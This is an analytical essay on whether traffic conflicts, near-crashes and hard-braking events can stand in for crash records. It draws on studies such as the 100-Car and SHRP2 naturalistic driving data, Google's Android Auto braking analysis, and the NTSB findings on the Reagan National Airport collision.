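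Confounding by traffic volume matters a great deal when comparing two drivers, or a human driver and an automated driving system, over the same roads. Their exposure is equal, so the part of the correlation between conflicts and crashes that comes from volume doesn't help predict which will crash more. The confounding matters less to a city that only wants to know where most crashes happen.

### Real conflicts on video

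The National Research Council's *Estimating Effectiveness of Safety Treatments in the Absence of Crash Data* (2023) counted rear-end conflicts in video of real traffic, recorded in October 2020 at ten junctions in Bellevue, Washington, and compared the hourly rates with rear-end crashes over the previous five years. The correlation was 0.59. For extreme conflicts alone, which a machine-learning model picked out using TTC and vehicle speeds, it was between 0.76 and 0.80, depending on the cut-off. Oppe had also reported better results for serious conflicts.

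With only ten junctions, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about −0.06 to 0.89 for all conflicts and from 0.34 to 0.95 for extreme conflicts at the most favourable cut-off. One junction had by far the most extreme conflicts and also the most crashes, and leaving it out lowers the correlation for extreme conflicts from 0.80 to 0.68. The researchers warned that the results were not robust. They did not account for traffic volume, so some of the correlation may reflect how busy the junctions were.

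In the same data, the ratio of crashes to conflicts does not appear to be constant. One junction on NE 4th Street had 39 rear-end conflicts per hour and 0.8 rear-end crashes per year. Another on the same street had 4 conflicts per hour and 1.6 crashes per year, so it had about 20 times as many crashes per conflict. These crash rates come from only four and eight crashes, so chance accounts for some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of 20.

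### Whether conflicts register a change to the road

In a before-and-after study, each junction is compared with itself, so much of the difference between places drops out. In Hauer's model:

crashes after / crashes before = (C after / C before) × (π after / π before)

If a change to a road doesn't affect π, the ratio of crashes to conflicts, then crashes fall by the same percentage as conflicts, and the analyst doesn't need to know π's value. But many road improvements are meant to change how drivers behave in an encounter, which can also change π.

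FHWA simulated a conventional four-way junction and a roundabout with the same traffic, then compared the conflicts with the crashes that published formulas predict for each design. Both measures favoured the roundabout in light traffic, with 80% fewer conflicts and 88% fewer predicted crashes. In heavy traffic, the roundabout had 44% more conflicts, mostly because cars changed lanes more often, but 68% fewer predicted crashes. A planner who relied on the heavy-traffic conflict count would have rejected the design with fewer predicted crashes. If the predictions are right, π, the number of crashes per conflict, was about four and a half times as high at the junction as at the roundabout in heavy traffic.

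The Bellevue study tested a smaller change, a signal that lets pedestrians start crossing three to seven seconds before cars get a green light. The cameras ran for roughly 30% more hours after the change than before, so the study compared the treated crossings with others that did not get the signal. Rear-end conflicts fell from 809 to 772 at the treated crossings and rose from 5,256 to 7,221 at the others. If the treated crossings had followed the same trend as the others, they would have had about 1,110 conflicts, so the estimated reduction is 31%.

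The National Research Council researchers converted this into crashes using two published models in which crashes vary with a power of the number of conflicts. One implied 11% fewer crashes and the other 24%. In 2018, Goughnour and colleagues had used crash records from 105 treated sites in three American cities to estimate a 13% reduction.

The match between 11% and 13% is encouraging, but it depends on which model is used. The power is 0.31 in the first model, about 0.74 in the second, and 1.42 in FHWA's best model of the British Columbia junctions. If conflicts fell by half, these models would predict that crashes fall by 19%, 40% and 63% respectively. All three models come from comparing different junctions, so using them for a before-and-after study assumes that a junction that loses conflicts becomes like one that always had fewer.

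The researchers also looked at extreme conflicts, which had correlated better with crashes. The estimated reductions were 17%, 14% and 9% at increasingly strict cut-offs, with standard errors of 11, 13 and 16 percentage points. These estimates are close to the 13% from crash records, but also consistent with no effect.

The new signal is mainly meant to protect pedestrians, but pedestrian conflicts, like crashes, were too few to give a precise estimate of its effect. The cameras recorded 15 pedestrian conflicts at the treated crossings before the change and 18 after it. The estimated reduction was 12%, with a standard error of 34 percentage points.

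### How good the crash records are

Supporters of conflict counting reply that these tests treat crash records as the truth, even though the records are poor too. *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* (2018), a manual for observers, points out that the number of crashes at a place varies from year to year even if nothing about the traffic changes. Researchers want to know the expected number, which nobody can observe, so on this view a crash count is also an indirect measure.

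Chance variation in recorded crashes limits how well any proxy can correlate with them. Suppose a group of junctions averages four recorded crashes each, and their expected numbers of crashes have a standard deviation of 1.6. The variance of the expected numbers is then 2.56, and chance adds another 4. Even a proxy that gave every junction's expected number exactly would have a correlation of only √(2.56/6.56) = 0.62 with the recorded crashes.

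Under-reporting adds a different kind of error. If the police hear about half of all crashes at every junction, π comes out at half its true value but the ranking of junctions doesn't change. Uneven reporting can change the ranking. Suppose two junctions each have 20 crashes a year. Drivers report 40% of the crashes at the first, which are mostly low-speed bumps, and 80% at the second, which are mostly crossing crashes. The records would show 8 and 16 crashes, so equal conflict counts at the two junctions would appear to be wrong even though they were right.

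However, poor crash records cannot explain the British Columbia result. Insurance claims include many crashes that never reach the police, and 38 crashes per junction per year is a large number. More importantly, traffic volume had a rank correlation of 0.788 with the same records, so they were good enough to show a strong relation.

### How much validation there is

Arun, Haque and colleagues (2021), in *A systematic review of traffic conflict-based safety measures*, reviewed 386 junction studies published between 2010 and 2019. The critical gaps they listed included a shortage of studies that validate conflict measures and a lack of suitable ways to estimate crash risk by severity. Most of the studies concerned junctions with traffic lights, and few measures were suitable for pedestrians and cyclists.

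*A Review of Surrogate Safety Measures Uses in Historical Crash Investigations* (Nikolaou et al., 2023) covers 34 studies that compare a proxy with crash records. Twenty used harsh braking, as Google researchers have since done on a much larger scale. Only seven used video, and four of those fitted extreme value models, which estimate crash rates from the closest near-misses.

Six of the seven video studies covered between four and ten junctions. They compared recordings of 3 to 40 hours with three to seven years of crashes. The crash period was at least a thousand times as long as the recording, so the researchers had to assume that a few hours of traffic was typical of several years.

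Sixteen of the 34 studies also list no measure of traffic volume among their variables, although two of the sixteen divided crashes by distance driven or by the number of vehicles.

Only one of the 34 studies used fatal crashes as its outcome. Mukherjee and Mitra (2020) recorded about 187,000 pedestrian crossings at 110 junctions and 54 stretches of road, and compared post-encroachment times with six years of pedestrian deaths. A second study used severe crashes at five junctions.

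Deaths are too rare at any one junction for most studies to use them. The 83 junctions in British Columbia had about 3,200 crashes a year in total. At the American ratio of 0.57 deaths per 100 reported crashes, they would have had about 18 deaths a year, or one per junction every four or five years. The true number was probably lower, because the crash count comes from insurance claims, which include many minor bumps.

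## Whether near-crashes and crashes have the same causes

Deaths at any one place are so rare that the case for counting near-misses usually rests on an argument about causes. If the same mistakes lead to near-misses and deaths, preventing those mistakes should reduce both. Safety engineers draw this as a pyramid, with many harmless events at the bottom and a few deaths at the top.

### The safety pyramid

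H. W. Heinrich, an American industrial safety engineer, proposed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. In 1987 the Swedish researcher Christer Hydén drew a similar pyramid for traffic. Ordinary encounters form its base, slight and then serious conflicts come above them, and fatal crashes are at the peak. The argument that people build on the pyramid goes like this:

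1. Harmless events outnumber harmful ones, in a fairly steady ratio.
2. Events at every level have the same causes.
3. So anything that reduces the harmless events will reduce deaths too.

Minor events certainly outnumber severe ones, but the ratio depends on what researchers count. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, had 11 near-crashes for every crash, and they cite simulation studies with about 20,000 conflicts per crash. The *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* lists 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes, which is fewer than two per crash. (Later releases of the data contain more events.)

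Even a steady ratio of near-crashes to crashes would not show that they have the same causes. Guo and colleagues imagine a workplace where a machine injures people's hands and objects falling from the roof kill people. The ratio of hand injuries to deaths could stay the same for years, but a guard on the machine would not prevent any deaths.

Heinrich claimed in 1941 that the main causes of no-injury accidents were "in average cases, identical with the predominant causes of major injuries". His co-authors allowed in the 1980 edition of his book, published after his death, that severe accidents might arise differently. Knipling and af Wåhlberg, in *The Heterogeneity Principle* (2019), describe this change and cite industrial cases in which safety programmes reduced minor injuries far more than major ones.

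Evidence suggests that the causes of road crashes change with severity. One American estimate is that 3% of drivers in no-injury crashes were drowsy, compared with 8% in injury crashes and 15% in fatal ones. In South Australia, extreme or illegal behaviour played a part in 66% of fatal car crashes and 18% of non-fatal ones. Alcohol and speeding also become more common as crashes get worse, but distraction follows a different pattern.

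If a programme ended drowsy driving and so prevented every crash involving a drowsy driver, no-injury crashes would fall by about 3% and fatal crashes by about 15%, on the American figures. Anyone watching only the minor crashes would miss most of the benefit. Crashes of different severity therefore share causes, but in different proportions. Heinrich's claim that the causes are identical is false for road crashes, and the size of the resulting error depends on which cause a safety measure removes.

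### Near-crashes in the 100-Car study

The first large test of whether near-crashes resemble crashes used data from *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, Phase II* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006). Researchers fitted 100 cars around Washington, D.C., with cameras, radar and accelerometers and recorded their drivers for about a year.

There was too much video to watch in full, so software flagged moments that met a trigger, such as braking at 0.6 g (about 5.9 m/s²) or more. Analysts then checked more than 110,000 of these. They coded a near-crash if someone had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid contact. Any measurable contact counted as a crash.

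The study recorded 761 near-crashes and 82 crashes, 69 of them with complete data. Most of the 69 were trivial. Only 12 appeared in police records, and five of those involved an injury or an airbag deployment. Another 36 were light contacts or tyre strikes. The study can therefore show whether near-crashes resemble minor crashes, but it provides almost no evidence on whether they resemble fatal ones.

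Guo and colleagues require that near-crashes used in place of crashes should have the same or similar causal mechanisms as crashes, and that the frequencies of the two should be strongly linked across different settings. Causes are hard to observe, so the team compared how often factors such as distraction, darkness and rain were present. Crashes averaged 2.04 of these factors and near-crashes 2.14, and no factor appeared only in crashes.

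That is fairly weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The same factors can be present in both crashes and near-crashes but matter much more in one than in the other. A test with 69 crashes could also easily miss a real difference, as the team acknowledged.

Across six kinds of weather, the number of near-crashes accounted for 99% of the variation in the number of crashes. This is weaker evidence of shared causes than it looks, because 92% of ordinary driving in the study took place in clear or cloudy weather, so both counts were bound to be highest then. Traffic volume creates the same problem at junctions.

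A more informative comparison, of 234 drivers, found that each additional near-crash was associated with 23% more expected crashes (the model's coefficient is 0.21, and e^0.21 = 1.23). The model did not include distance driven, so some of this association probably arises because people who drive farther have more of both.

### What happens when researchers pool the two

Researchers often add near-crashes to crashes to get a larger sample. They then calculate an odds ratio, which compares how common a factor is in dangerous events and in ordinary driving. Let A be the number of crashes with the factor, say a drowsy driver, and B the number without it. Let C and D be the numbers of ordinary driving samples with and without it. Then:

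odds ratio = (A × D) / (B × C)

A value of 1 means the factor makes no difference. Now suppose there are a near-crashes for each crash when the factor is present, and b when it is absent. Adding the near-crashes multiplies A by 1 + a and B by 1 + b, so:

pooled odds ratio = odds ratio × (1 + a) / (1 + b)

If the number of near-crashes per crash is the same with and without a risk factor, pooling near-crashes with crashes doesn't change the estimated odds ratio and makes it more precise. Guo and colleagues proved this and illustrated it with 15 invented crashes that gave an odds ratio of 4 for distraction. Adding 45 near-crashes in the same proportions left the ratio at 4. When they instead gave undistracted drivers four times as many near-crashes per crash as distracted drivers, the ratio fell to 1.43 and was no longer statistically significant.

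The real data were closer to the second case. There were 12.8 near-crashes per crash on dry roads, but only 5.9 on wet, icy or snowy roads. Pooling therefore halved the odds ratio for a slippery road, from 3.11 to 1.56. The table gives all five factors the team tested, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Factor | Odds ratio, crashes alone | Odds ratio, crashes and near-crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
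| Drowsy driver | 7.12 (3.94–12.87) | 4.32 (3.48–5.36) |
| Complex distraction, such as dialling | 5.58 (2.23–13.98) | 4.29 (3.11–5.91) |
| Road not dry | 3.11 (1.81–5.33) | 1.56 (1.28–1.90) |
| Bad weather | 1.79 (0.89–3.63) | 1.12 (0.87–1.44) |
| Not daylight | 1.40 (0.86–2.28) | 1.21 (1.04–1.40) |

Pooling near-crashes with crashes reduced the estimated danger every time. Guo and colleagues concluded that pooled results are conservative, so a factor that looks dangerous in them is probably at least that dangerous in crashes.

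Pooling crashes with near-crashes doesn't bias the result in the same direction for every factor. Ice and drowsiness make dangerous situations harder to escape, so more of them end in a crash. A factor that makes escape easier should have the opposite effect on the result, and the team's traffic figures contain an example. There were 41 crashes and 244 near-crashes in free-flowing traffic, compared with 7 and 191 in denser but stable traffic. By the formula above, pooling would make the risk in denser traffic, relative to free-flowing traffic, look about four times as high as it does from crashes alone. Guo and colleagues suggest that drivers may be more alert in heavy traffic. The factor of four is uncertain because it depends on seven crashes, but the ratio of crashes to near-crashes varied with traffic density by far more than chance would explain.

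### The objection that these events are not like serious crashes

Ronald Knipling, an American truck-safety researcher, criticized this method in *Naturalistic Driving Events* (2015). He objected mainly to studies that use "safety-critical events" to decide how long truck drivers may work. These events include near-crashes, hard braking, swerves and sometimes drifting out of a lane. In one study of working hours, only four of the 2,197 events were crashes.

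Knipling argues that crashes are defined by their consequences, whereas researchers choose which manoeuvres count as events and where to set the thresholds. If they lower the threshold for hard braking, the data contain more rear-end conflicts, although the danger on the road hasn't changed. He compared 915 truck events with a national sample of truck crashes that killed or injured someone:

| | Truck events | Injury and fatal crashes |
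| --- | --- | --- |
| Truck driver made no attempt to avoid contact | 1.5% | 43.8% |
| Truck hit, or would have hit, the vehicle ahead | 43.1% | 12.3% |
| Truck was at fault | 80.9% | 55.3% |
| Truck driver fell asleep | 0.1% | 3.8% |

The last row matters most for rules on working hours. In one truck study, events were least common just before dawn, when crashes caused by sleep are most common. In another, the risk of an event was 1.9 times as high when drivers were less tired. One likely reason is that roads are emptier at night, so tired drivers have fewer vehicles to brake for. A regulator who relied on these counts might conclude that tired drivers are safer.

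The 100-Car data do not have this problem. Drivers were drowsy in 97 of the 761 near-crashes, and the odds ratio for drowsiness is about 4.1 even when crashes are excluded. Knipling's point about fatigue is therefore a strong objection to using mixed collections of truck events, but a much weaker one to using near-crashes in cars.

The dispute over drivers' reactions is partly about what counts as a cause. In the 100-Car study, drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes and 66% of crashes. When the danger was a vehicle ahead, all 377 drivers in near-crashes reacted, but nine of the 14 in crashes did not. Guo and colleagues say this difference is not evidence of different causes, because they use "causes" to mean the risk factors that start an event, not the driver's last response. Knipling replies that investigators often treat a missing or faulty response as the cause of a crash. Such errors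 made up 65% of the known driver errors in the national truck study.

The difference in reactions arises partly because a near-crash, by definition, requires an evasive manoeuvre, so a driver who does nothing can be in one only if somebody else takes evasive action. But Knipling is right that reactions matter for predicting crashes, because they help determine how many dangerous events end in a crash.

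Knipling also found that crashes and near-crashes happen in different ways. Events involving an object, a parked car or only one vehicle made up 54% of the crashes but only 8% of the near-crashes. The mix of conflict types in near-crashes correlated at 0.44 with the mix in crashes. Knipling and af Wåhlberg add that the near-crash mix correlated at 0.96 with the mix in even milder incidents.

Most of this mismatch comes from the trivial crashes. Of the 12 crashes that were reported to the police, only two involved no other moving vehicle. Eight (67%) were collisions with a vehicle ahead or behind, and such conflicts made up 59% of near-crashes. Similarly, in the larger SHRP2 study, rear-end collisions made up 54% of the 98 most severe crashes but only 12% of the 597 minor contacts.

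Near-crashes may therefore resemble moderately serious crashes more than they resemble light bumps. Fatal crashes, however, involve a different mix of events. In 2012, crashes in which a car crossed the centre of the road and collided head-on with a truck made up 18% of fatal truck crashes but 0.2% of those that only damaged property. The 100-Car study recorded 27 near-crashes but no crashes with oncoming traffic, so it cannot show how often such encounters are fatal.

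### How selection separates near-crashes from crashes

If near-crashes and crashes are on a single scale, the closest near-crashes should be nearly the same as crashes. Jonasson and Rootzen (2014) tested this on the 100-Car data in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* and found a "severe discrepancy" for cars that ran into, or nearly ran into, the vehicle ahead.

*Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, an earlier presentation of the work by Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud, reports that only 29 of 384 near-crashes of this kind had radar signals good enough to determine the minimum time-to-collision. The researchers used an extreme value model to estimate from these 29 how often the time would have reached zero. The model predicted between 0.07 and 0.09 crashes, but the study had recorded 14, more than 150 times as many.

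Most of the gap seems to come from how the study identified events. Twelve of the 14 crashes happened in stop-and-start traffic, while the usable near-crashes all happened at higher speeds. A driver who rolls forward in a queue and stops just short of the next car doesn't need to brake hard, so the software probably wouldn't flag a near-crash. If the driver touches the next car's bumper, the study counts a crash.

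Other near-crashes can go unrecorded in a similar way. Four cars were hit from behind after standing still for more than two seconds, but the study recorded no near-crashes of that kind. It also recorded three crashes that began with the driver reversing, but no such near-crashes. Guo and colleagues note that near-crashes are hard to identify at such low speeds.

Jonasson and Rootzen concluded that the problem lay with the study's crashes, which had little relevance to safety for this type of collision. A near-crash at 80 km/h may well reveal more about fatal crashes than a bump in a queue does, but the 100-Car study had too few serious crashes to test this.

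The researchers also looked for causes that grew stronger as near-crashes came closer to being crashes. The minimum time-to-collision was unrelated to speed or to how long drivers had looked away from the road during a three-second window. The only possible link was to the length of the glance that overlapped the start of the danger, and with so few events, this is only a reason to study it further. Jonasson and colleagues concluded that selection bias has no general answer, and that each kind of near-crash needs its own analysis.

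### Choosing which near-misses to count

Andrew Tarko, a road-safety researcher at Purdue University, has proposed a stricter definition that answers part of the objection. He counts a close encounter as a conflict only if it results from a failure, such as not seeing another car or misjudging its speed. A driver who deliberately pulls into a short gap and stays in control has not had a conflict under this definition, even if the time-to-collision was very low.

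This makes the argument for common causes more plausible. If a driver fails to notice that the car ahead is stopping, then looks up and brakes in time, the same failure with a slightly later glance would end in a crash. Deliberate closeness has no such link to a crash and may only reflect driving style. In the 100-Car study's list of what set events off, the largest category was a vehicle ahead slowing down, with 175 near-crashes and no crashes at all. Some of those drivers may simply have been used to braking late. (The main text of the same report describes the largest group as drivers closing on a slower vehicle, with 155 near-crashes.)

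It can be hard for an analyst to tell from a recording whether the driver made a mistake. A camera facing the driver can show a glance at a phone, but a roadside camera can't. Restricting the count to events involving a driver's mistake also leaves the problem of severity, since mistakes at walking pace and at motorway speed both count.

As a remedy, Knipling proposed choosing a specific type of crash, selecting events that match it, and weighting them until their characteristics agree with those of the crashes. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) uses a similar method, selecting near-crashes that resembled recorded rear-end crashes and weighting them so that the combined data kept the distributions of the crash data. This works well for describing how the vehicle ahead moves, because the same braking can lead to a crash or a near-crash. It can't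 show how often the following driver reacts too late, which has to be estimated from crashes or a separate model of drivers.

Other researchers have tried to separate serious near-crashes from mild ones. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (2024) points out that this isn't easy, because there is no impact to measure. For *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), analysts rated 2,000 SHRP2 near-crashes by hand and compared them with crashes at four levels of severity. The results supported using near-crashes to study events of moderate and high severity, but the report left the most extreme crashes, which are the most likely to kill, to future research.

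### Close approaches at Reagan National Airport

Near-misses did precede deaths in one aviation case. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, D.C., killing all 67 people aboard. In March, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a preliminary report that included the record of earlier close approaches.

Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport had 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings. On 15,214 occasions, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of these, about two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

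The NTSB could also identify a specific cause. The jet's approach to Runway 33 crossed a helicopter route along the river. A helicopter at the route's 200-foot limit could pass only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach. Records going back to 2011 showed that helicopters triggered at least one cockpit collision alert a month. Two thirds of the encounters happened at night, and in more than half the helicopter may have been above its altitude limit. The collision also happened at night, with the helicopter at about 278 feet.

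This is much better evidence of a common cause than a pyramid of counts, but it is poor evidence about how often close approaches lead to a collision. Even if one collision per 85 very close approaches came from a fair sample, the 95% range for the true rate would run from about 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 15. The sample isn't fair, because investigators examined this airport after a collision there. A proper test would also have to include the other airports where aircraft come close to each other without colliding.

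In December 2024, before the collision, an official could have cited the same record of 15,214 close approaches without a collision as proof that pilots and controllers were managing the risk. The count alone could not show whether they were, but the 75-foot gap was a good reason to doubt it. The NTSB recommended closing that part of the helicopter route whenever Runway 33, or the same runway in the opposite direction, was in use. It did not need to know how many close approaches it takes to produce a collision to make that recommendation.

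## Hard braking as a sign of danger

Hard-braking events are decelerations stronger than a set threshold. They are easy to record because a car can detect them from its own speed alone, and they point to dangerous moments. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* reports that when analysts ran a dozen automatic triggers over 5.5 million trips in the SHRP2 study of instrumented cars, a deceleration trigger had the highest share of genuine crashes and near-crashes.

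### Where to set the threshold

Researchers give thresholds in m/s² or as fractions of g, the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²). Hossain et al., who studied New Jersey interstates, used 6 feet per second squared, just under 0.2 g. Google's researchers have used two thresholds. Liu, Racz and colleagues (2022), in *Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services*, counted braking of at least 5 m/s². For the company's newer study, Arora and Li (2026), in *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, give 3 m/s². Studies of individual drivers go as high as 0.75 g. (California's reporting rule for automated vehicles also covers hard braking.)

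| Setting | Threshold | In g | Distance to stop from 50 km/h at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Jersey interstates | 1.8 m/s² | 0.19 | 53 m |
| Google, 2026 | 3 m/s² | 0.31 | 32 m |
| Teenage drivers in Virginia | 4.4 m/s² | 0.45 | 22 m |
| Google, 2022 | 5 m/s² | 0.51 | 19 m |
| Drivers aged 75 and over in Sydney | 7.35 m/s² | 0.75 | 13 m |

The lower thresholds count some ordinary driving as hard braking. A driver at 50 km/h who is 45 m from a traffic light when it turns yellow, and who takes a second to react, must brake at 3.1 m/s² to stop at the line. That counts at Google's newer threshold but not at its older one. Claims Journal (2015) reported that, in data from the American insurer Progressive, the most aggressive 1% of stops from 60 mph took 12 seconds, an average deceleration of 2.2 m/s². The New Jersey threshold is lower than that average, so it would count all of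 those stops and probably many gentler ones.

High deceleration thresholds capture few events. *Naturalistic rapid deceleration data* lists 473 events at a threshold of 0.75 g from 182 Sydney drivers over periods of up to a year, an average of fewer than three per driver. With so few events, much of the difference between drivers is due to chance.

The choice of threshold can also reverse a comparison between drivers. One driver might brake late at every light and make 40 stops a month at 0.35 g but none harder. Another might usually brake gently, but once a month notice a stopped car late and brake at 0.7 g. With a threshold of 0.3 g, the first driver looks 40 times as dangerous as the second, but with a threshold of 0.5 g, only the second has any events.

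The AAA Foundation's *Predictors of Rapid Deceleration Events among Older Drivers* (2020) suggests that rapid decelerations at 0.35 g may reflect risky driving by capable drivers, while those at 0.75 g may reflect errors or lapses by drivers whose abilities have declined.

In *Decision-adjusted driver risk predictive models using kinematics information*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out that no standard threshold exists and that researchers usually choose one by judgement. Definitions of a near-crash also vary. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* cites one that requires a longitudinal acceleration of only −1.5 m/s² and a small sideways acceleration. The 100-Car study used a braking trigger about four times as strong, and analysts then checked the video.

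Even with the same threshold, one device can record a hard-braking event that another misses. Suppose a driver brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second. A fast accelerometer records 6 m/s², but a device that uses the change in speed over a full second records 3 m/s². *The Harsh Truth* (La Grotteria, Santi and colleagues, 2026), a study of Milan, used data from a fleet with both kinds of device, and the researchers had to put the readings on one scale.

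Braking is even harder to detect with phones, because dropping one on the floor of the car registers as a large acceleration. Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish real braking from phone movements, using wheel speed to determine which events were real. When they set it to find 60% of the real events, 87% of the events it reported were real. In most of the five American regions they studied, the correlation between hard braking and crashes rose as they filtered out more false events.

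Some events recorded as hard braking must be impacts or sensor errors. A memorandum on Georgia's roads, hosted by the traffic-data company StreetLight Data, describes a week of braking events from November 2025 with magnitudes of up to 2.14 g, and ordinary tyres can't slow a car that quickly.

### The Google study

Li and colleagues at Google ran the largest test of whether hard braking tracks crashes. They used September 2025 braking data from Android Auto, which connects a phone to a car's screen and can read the car's wheel speed during navigation. For each road segment, they divided the number of hard-braking events by the distance those cars drove there. They compared this rate with about 1.7 million police-reported crashes over roughly ten years on 166,000 segments in Virginia and California.

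Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many road segments as reported crashes did, though the crash figure appears to be a monthly count. This wider coverage is an advantage on quiet roads, where years can pass between crashes, but it doesn't show that hard braking identifies danger accurately. Counting gentler braking as hard would raise the ratio further without improving the measure.

To test the link, the team used a negative binomial model, a standard tool for crash counts. The simpler Poisson model assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, and real crash counts scatter more widely than that, so the negative binomial adds a parameter for the extra scatter. In simplified form:

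expected crashes = exposure × e^(β₀ + β₁ × log(braking rate) + other terms)

The other terms adjust for the type of road, the number of lanes, ramps and bends. If the logarithm is natural, the crash rate is proportional to the braking rate raised to the power β₁, so doubling the braking rate multiplies expected crashes by 2^β₁.

| | Virginia | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Road segments | 65,518 | 100,102 |
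| Reported crashes | 428,046 | 1,309,059 |
| β₁ (standard error) | 0.23 (0.02) | 0.02 (0.007) |
| Extra crashes if braking doubles, natural log | 17% | 1.4% |
| Extra crashes if braking doubles, base-ten log | 7% | 0.6% |
| Extra crashes if the segment contains a ramp | 68% | 246% |

Both braking coefficients are statistically significant, which means that chance alone would rarely produce them if there were no link. That doesn't make the link strong, because a study of 100,000 segments can detect a very small effect. California's effect is small: on the natural-log reading, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 2.4% more crashes for a doubling of hard braking. Even if the link were entirely causal, a road agency that halved hard braking on a segment could expect 1.4% fewer crashes in California and 15% fewer in Virginia.

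The true link may be stronger than these coefficients suggest, because noise in a predictor tends to pull its coefficient towards zero. One month of braking is a noisy sample, and the privacy method Google applied typically adds random noise. Both states had these problems, though, so they don't readily explain why Virginia's coefficient is more than ten times California's. Li and colleagues suggest differences in traffic, infrastructure and driving habits as possible reasons. With a gap that large, the coefficient from one state can't be used to predict crashes in the other.

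The number of hard brakes per crash also depends on the kind of road. California's local roads average 0.03 hard brakes per mile and 7.5 crashes per million miles, or about 4,000 hard brakes per crash. Its freeways average 0.003 hard brakes per mile and 5.1 crashes per million miles, or about 600 per crash. These ratios are rough because the braking rates are rounded. Freeways have about a tenth as many hard brakes per mile as local roads, but their crash rate is only a third lower, so comparing the two by braking alone would overstate how much safer freeways are. *Analyzing the Suitability of Vehicle Telematics Data as a Surrogate Safety Measure* reports that the ratio of hard braking to crashes also varies notably between peak hours, quieter periods and night.

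Google's main example is a merge between Highways 101 and 880 in the San Francisco Bay Area. It has had a crash about every six weeks for a decade. Its hard-braking rate is about 70 times the average for Californian freeways and in the top 1% of segments in the state. Arora and Li write that the braking data revealed this merge without the crash reports.

This segment is in the top 1% for hard braking, but so are about a thousand others, and the paper presents this one as the freeway segment with the highest crash rate. To judge how well hard braking warns of crashes, a road agency would need to know how many of the others also have high crash rates. In the fitted model, hard braking accounts for little of this segment's crash rate. With California's coefficient, 70 times as much hard braking is associated with only 9% more crashes, while a ramp is associated with about three and a half times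 as many.

The timing of the data also limits the conclusion. The braking data come from one recent month and the crashes from the preceding years, so the study shows only that places with a history of crashes have more hard braking now. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the link can therefore reflect only stable features, such as road layout and local habits. A stronger test would use this year's braking to predict next year's crashes, and check whether those predictions are more accurate than ones based on traffic volume and road type.

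Hossain et al. used New Jersey braking and crash data from the same six months of 2024, covering about 45,000 crashes on one-mile segments. Each additional hard-braking event was associated with about 1% more expected crashes. Google's California figure of 1.4% is for a doubling of events. In the New Jersey model, doubling from 100 events to 200 would multiply expected crashes by 2.7.

All of these studies use crashes as the outcome, and Arora and Li specify crashes "of any severity level". A segment with minor collisions in queues can therefore have the same crash rate as one with fatal high-speed crashes. At the national ratio of 0.57 deaths per 100 reported crashes, the 1.7 million crashes in the Google study would have involved roughly 10,000 deaths. That might be enough to test directly whether hard braking is associated with deaths.

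### Dangerous roads and dangerous drivers

Arora and Li say that their results support no conclusions about the risk of a driver's behaviour independently of the location. This matters because a road can force careful drivers to brake hard. At the rates above, a car passing through 100 m of the Bay Area merge brakes hard about 0.013 times on average, so an average driver who passes through it 500 times a year would brake hard there six or seven times. The same number of trips on 100 m of average Californian freeway would produce about 0.1 hard brakes.

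In Milan, La Grotteria and colleagues matched 3.4 million episodes of harsh braking and acceleration to 24,673 street segments. They scored the segments by weighting episodes by severity, from 1 for the mildest class to 4 for those above 7 m/s². After adjusting for traffic, they found higher scores on wider streets, near crossings and public-transport stops, and where drivers had a more open view. Compared with streets beside physically separated cycle paths, scores were 19.5% higher beside painted cycle lanes and 11.5% higher where cyclists shared the lane with cars.

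Those figures show that street design is associated with harsh driving, but the only outcome measured is the harshness score. A city that treated that score as a measure of danger to cyclists would conclude that painted lanes are more dangerous than no lanes. That could be true, but only data on cyclist crashes or injuries could show it.

Hard braking may also be a response to someone else's mistake. If a driver cuts into a short gap and the car behind brakes at 0.5 g, the event is recorded only against the driver behind. If a third car then has to brake hard too, one mistake produces two events, both recorded against drivers who didn't make it.

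An analyst can reduce the effect of the road by dividing a driver's hard-braking count by the count expected for average drivers on the same segments at the same hours. In *How Much Is Too Much?*, Kalantari, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) criticize fixed thresholds for ignoring differences between drivers and changes over time, and propose thresholds that adapt to context. But if a threshold adapts to a driver's own habits, someone who always brakes late may look normal.

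### How well hard braking identifies risky drivers

The best-known evidence comes from 42 newly licensed teenagers in Virginia, whose cars carried cameras and accelerometers for 18 months. In *Do elevated gravitational-force events while driving predict crashes and near crashes?* (2012), Simons-Morton, Zhang and colleagues counted hard braking together with rapid starts and sharp turns. Across drivers, the rate of these events had a correlation of 0.60 with the rate of crashes and near-crashes.

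They also tested prediction over time, which the Google study did not. Each one-unit increase in a month's event rate raised the odds of a crash or near-crash the next month by 7% (an odds ratio of 1.07). The effect of one unit is small, but the teenagers' rates ranged from almost zero to 50 events per 100 miles, according to Scientific American's *New Driver Style Predicts Crash Risk*. If the unit is one event per 100 miles, an increase of ten would roughly double the odds. The model's area under the curve was 0.76, meaning it had a 76% chance of scoring a randomly chosen month with a crash or near-crash higher than one without, compared with 50% for guessing.

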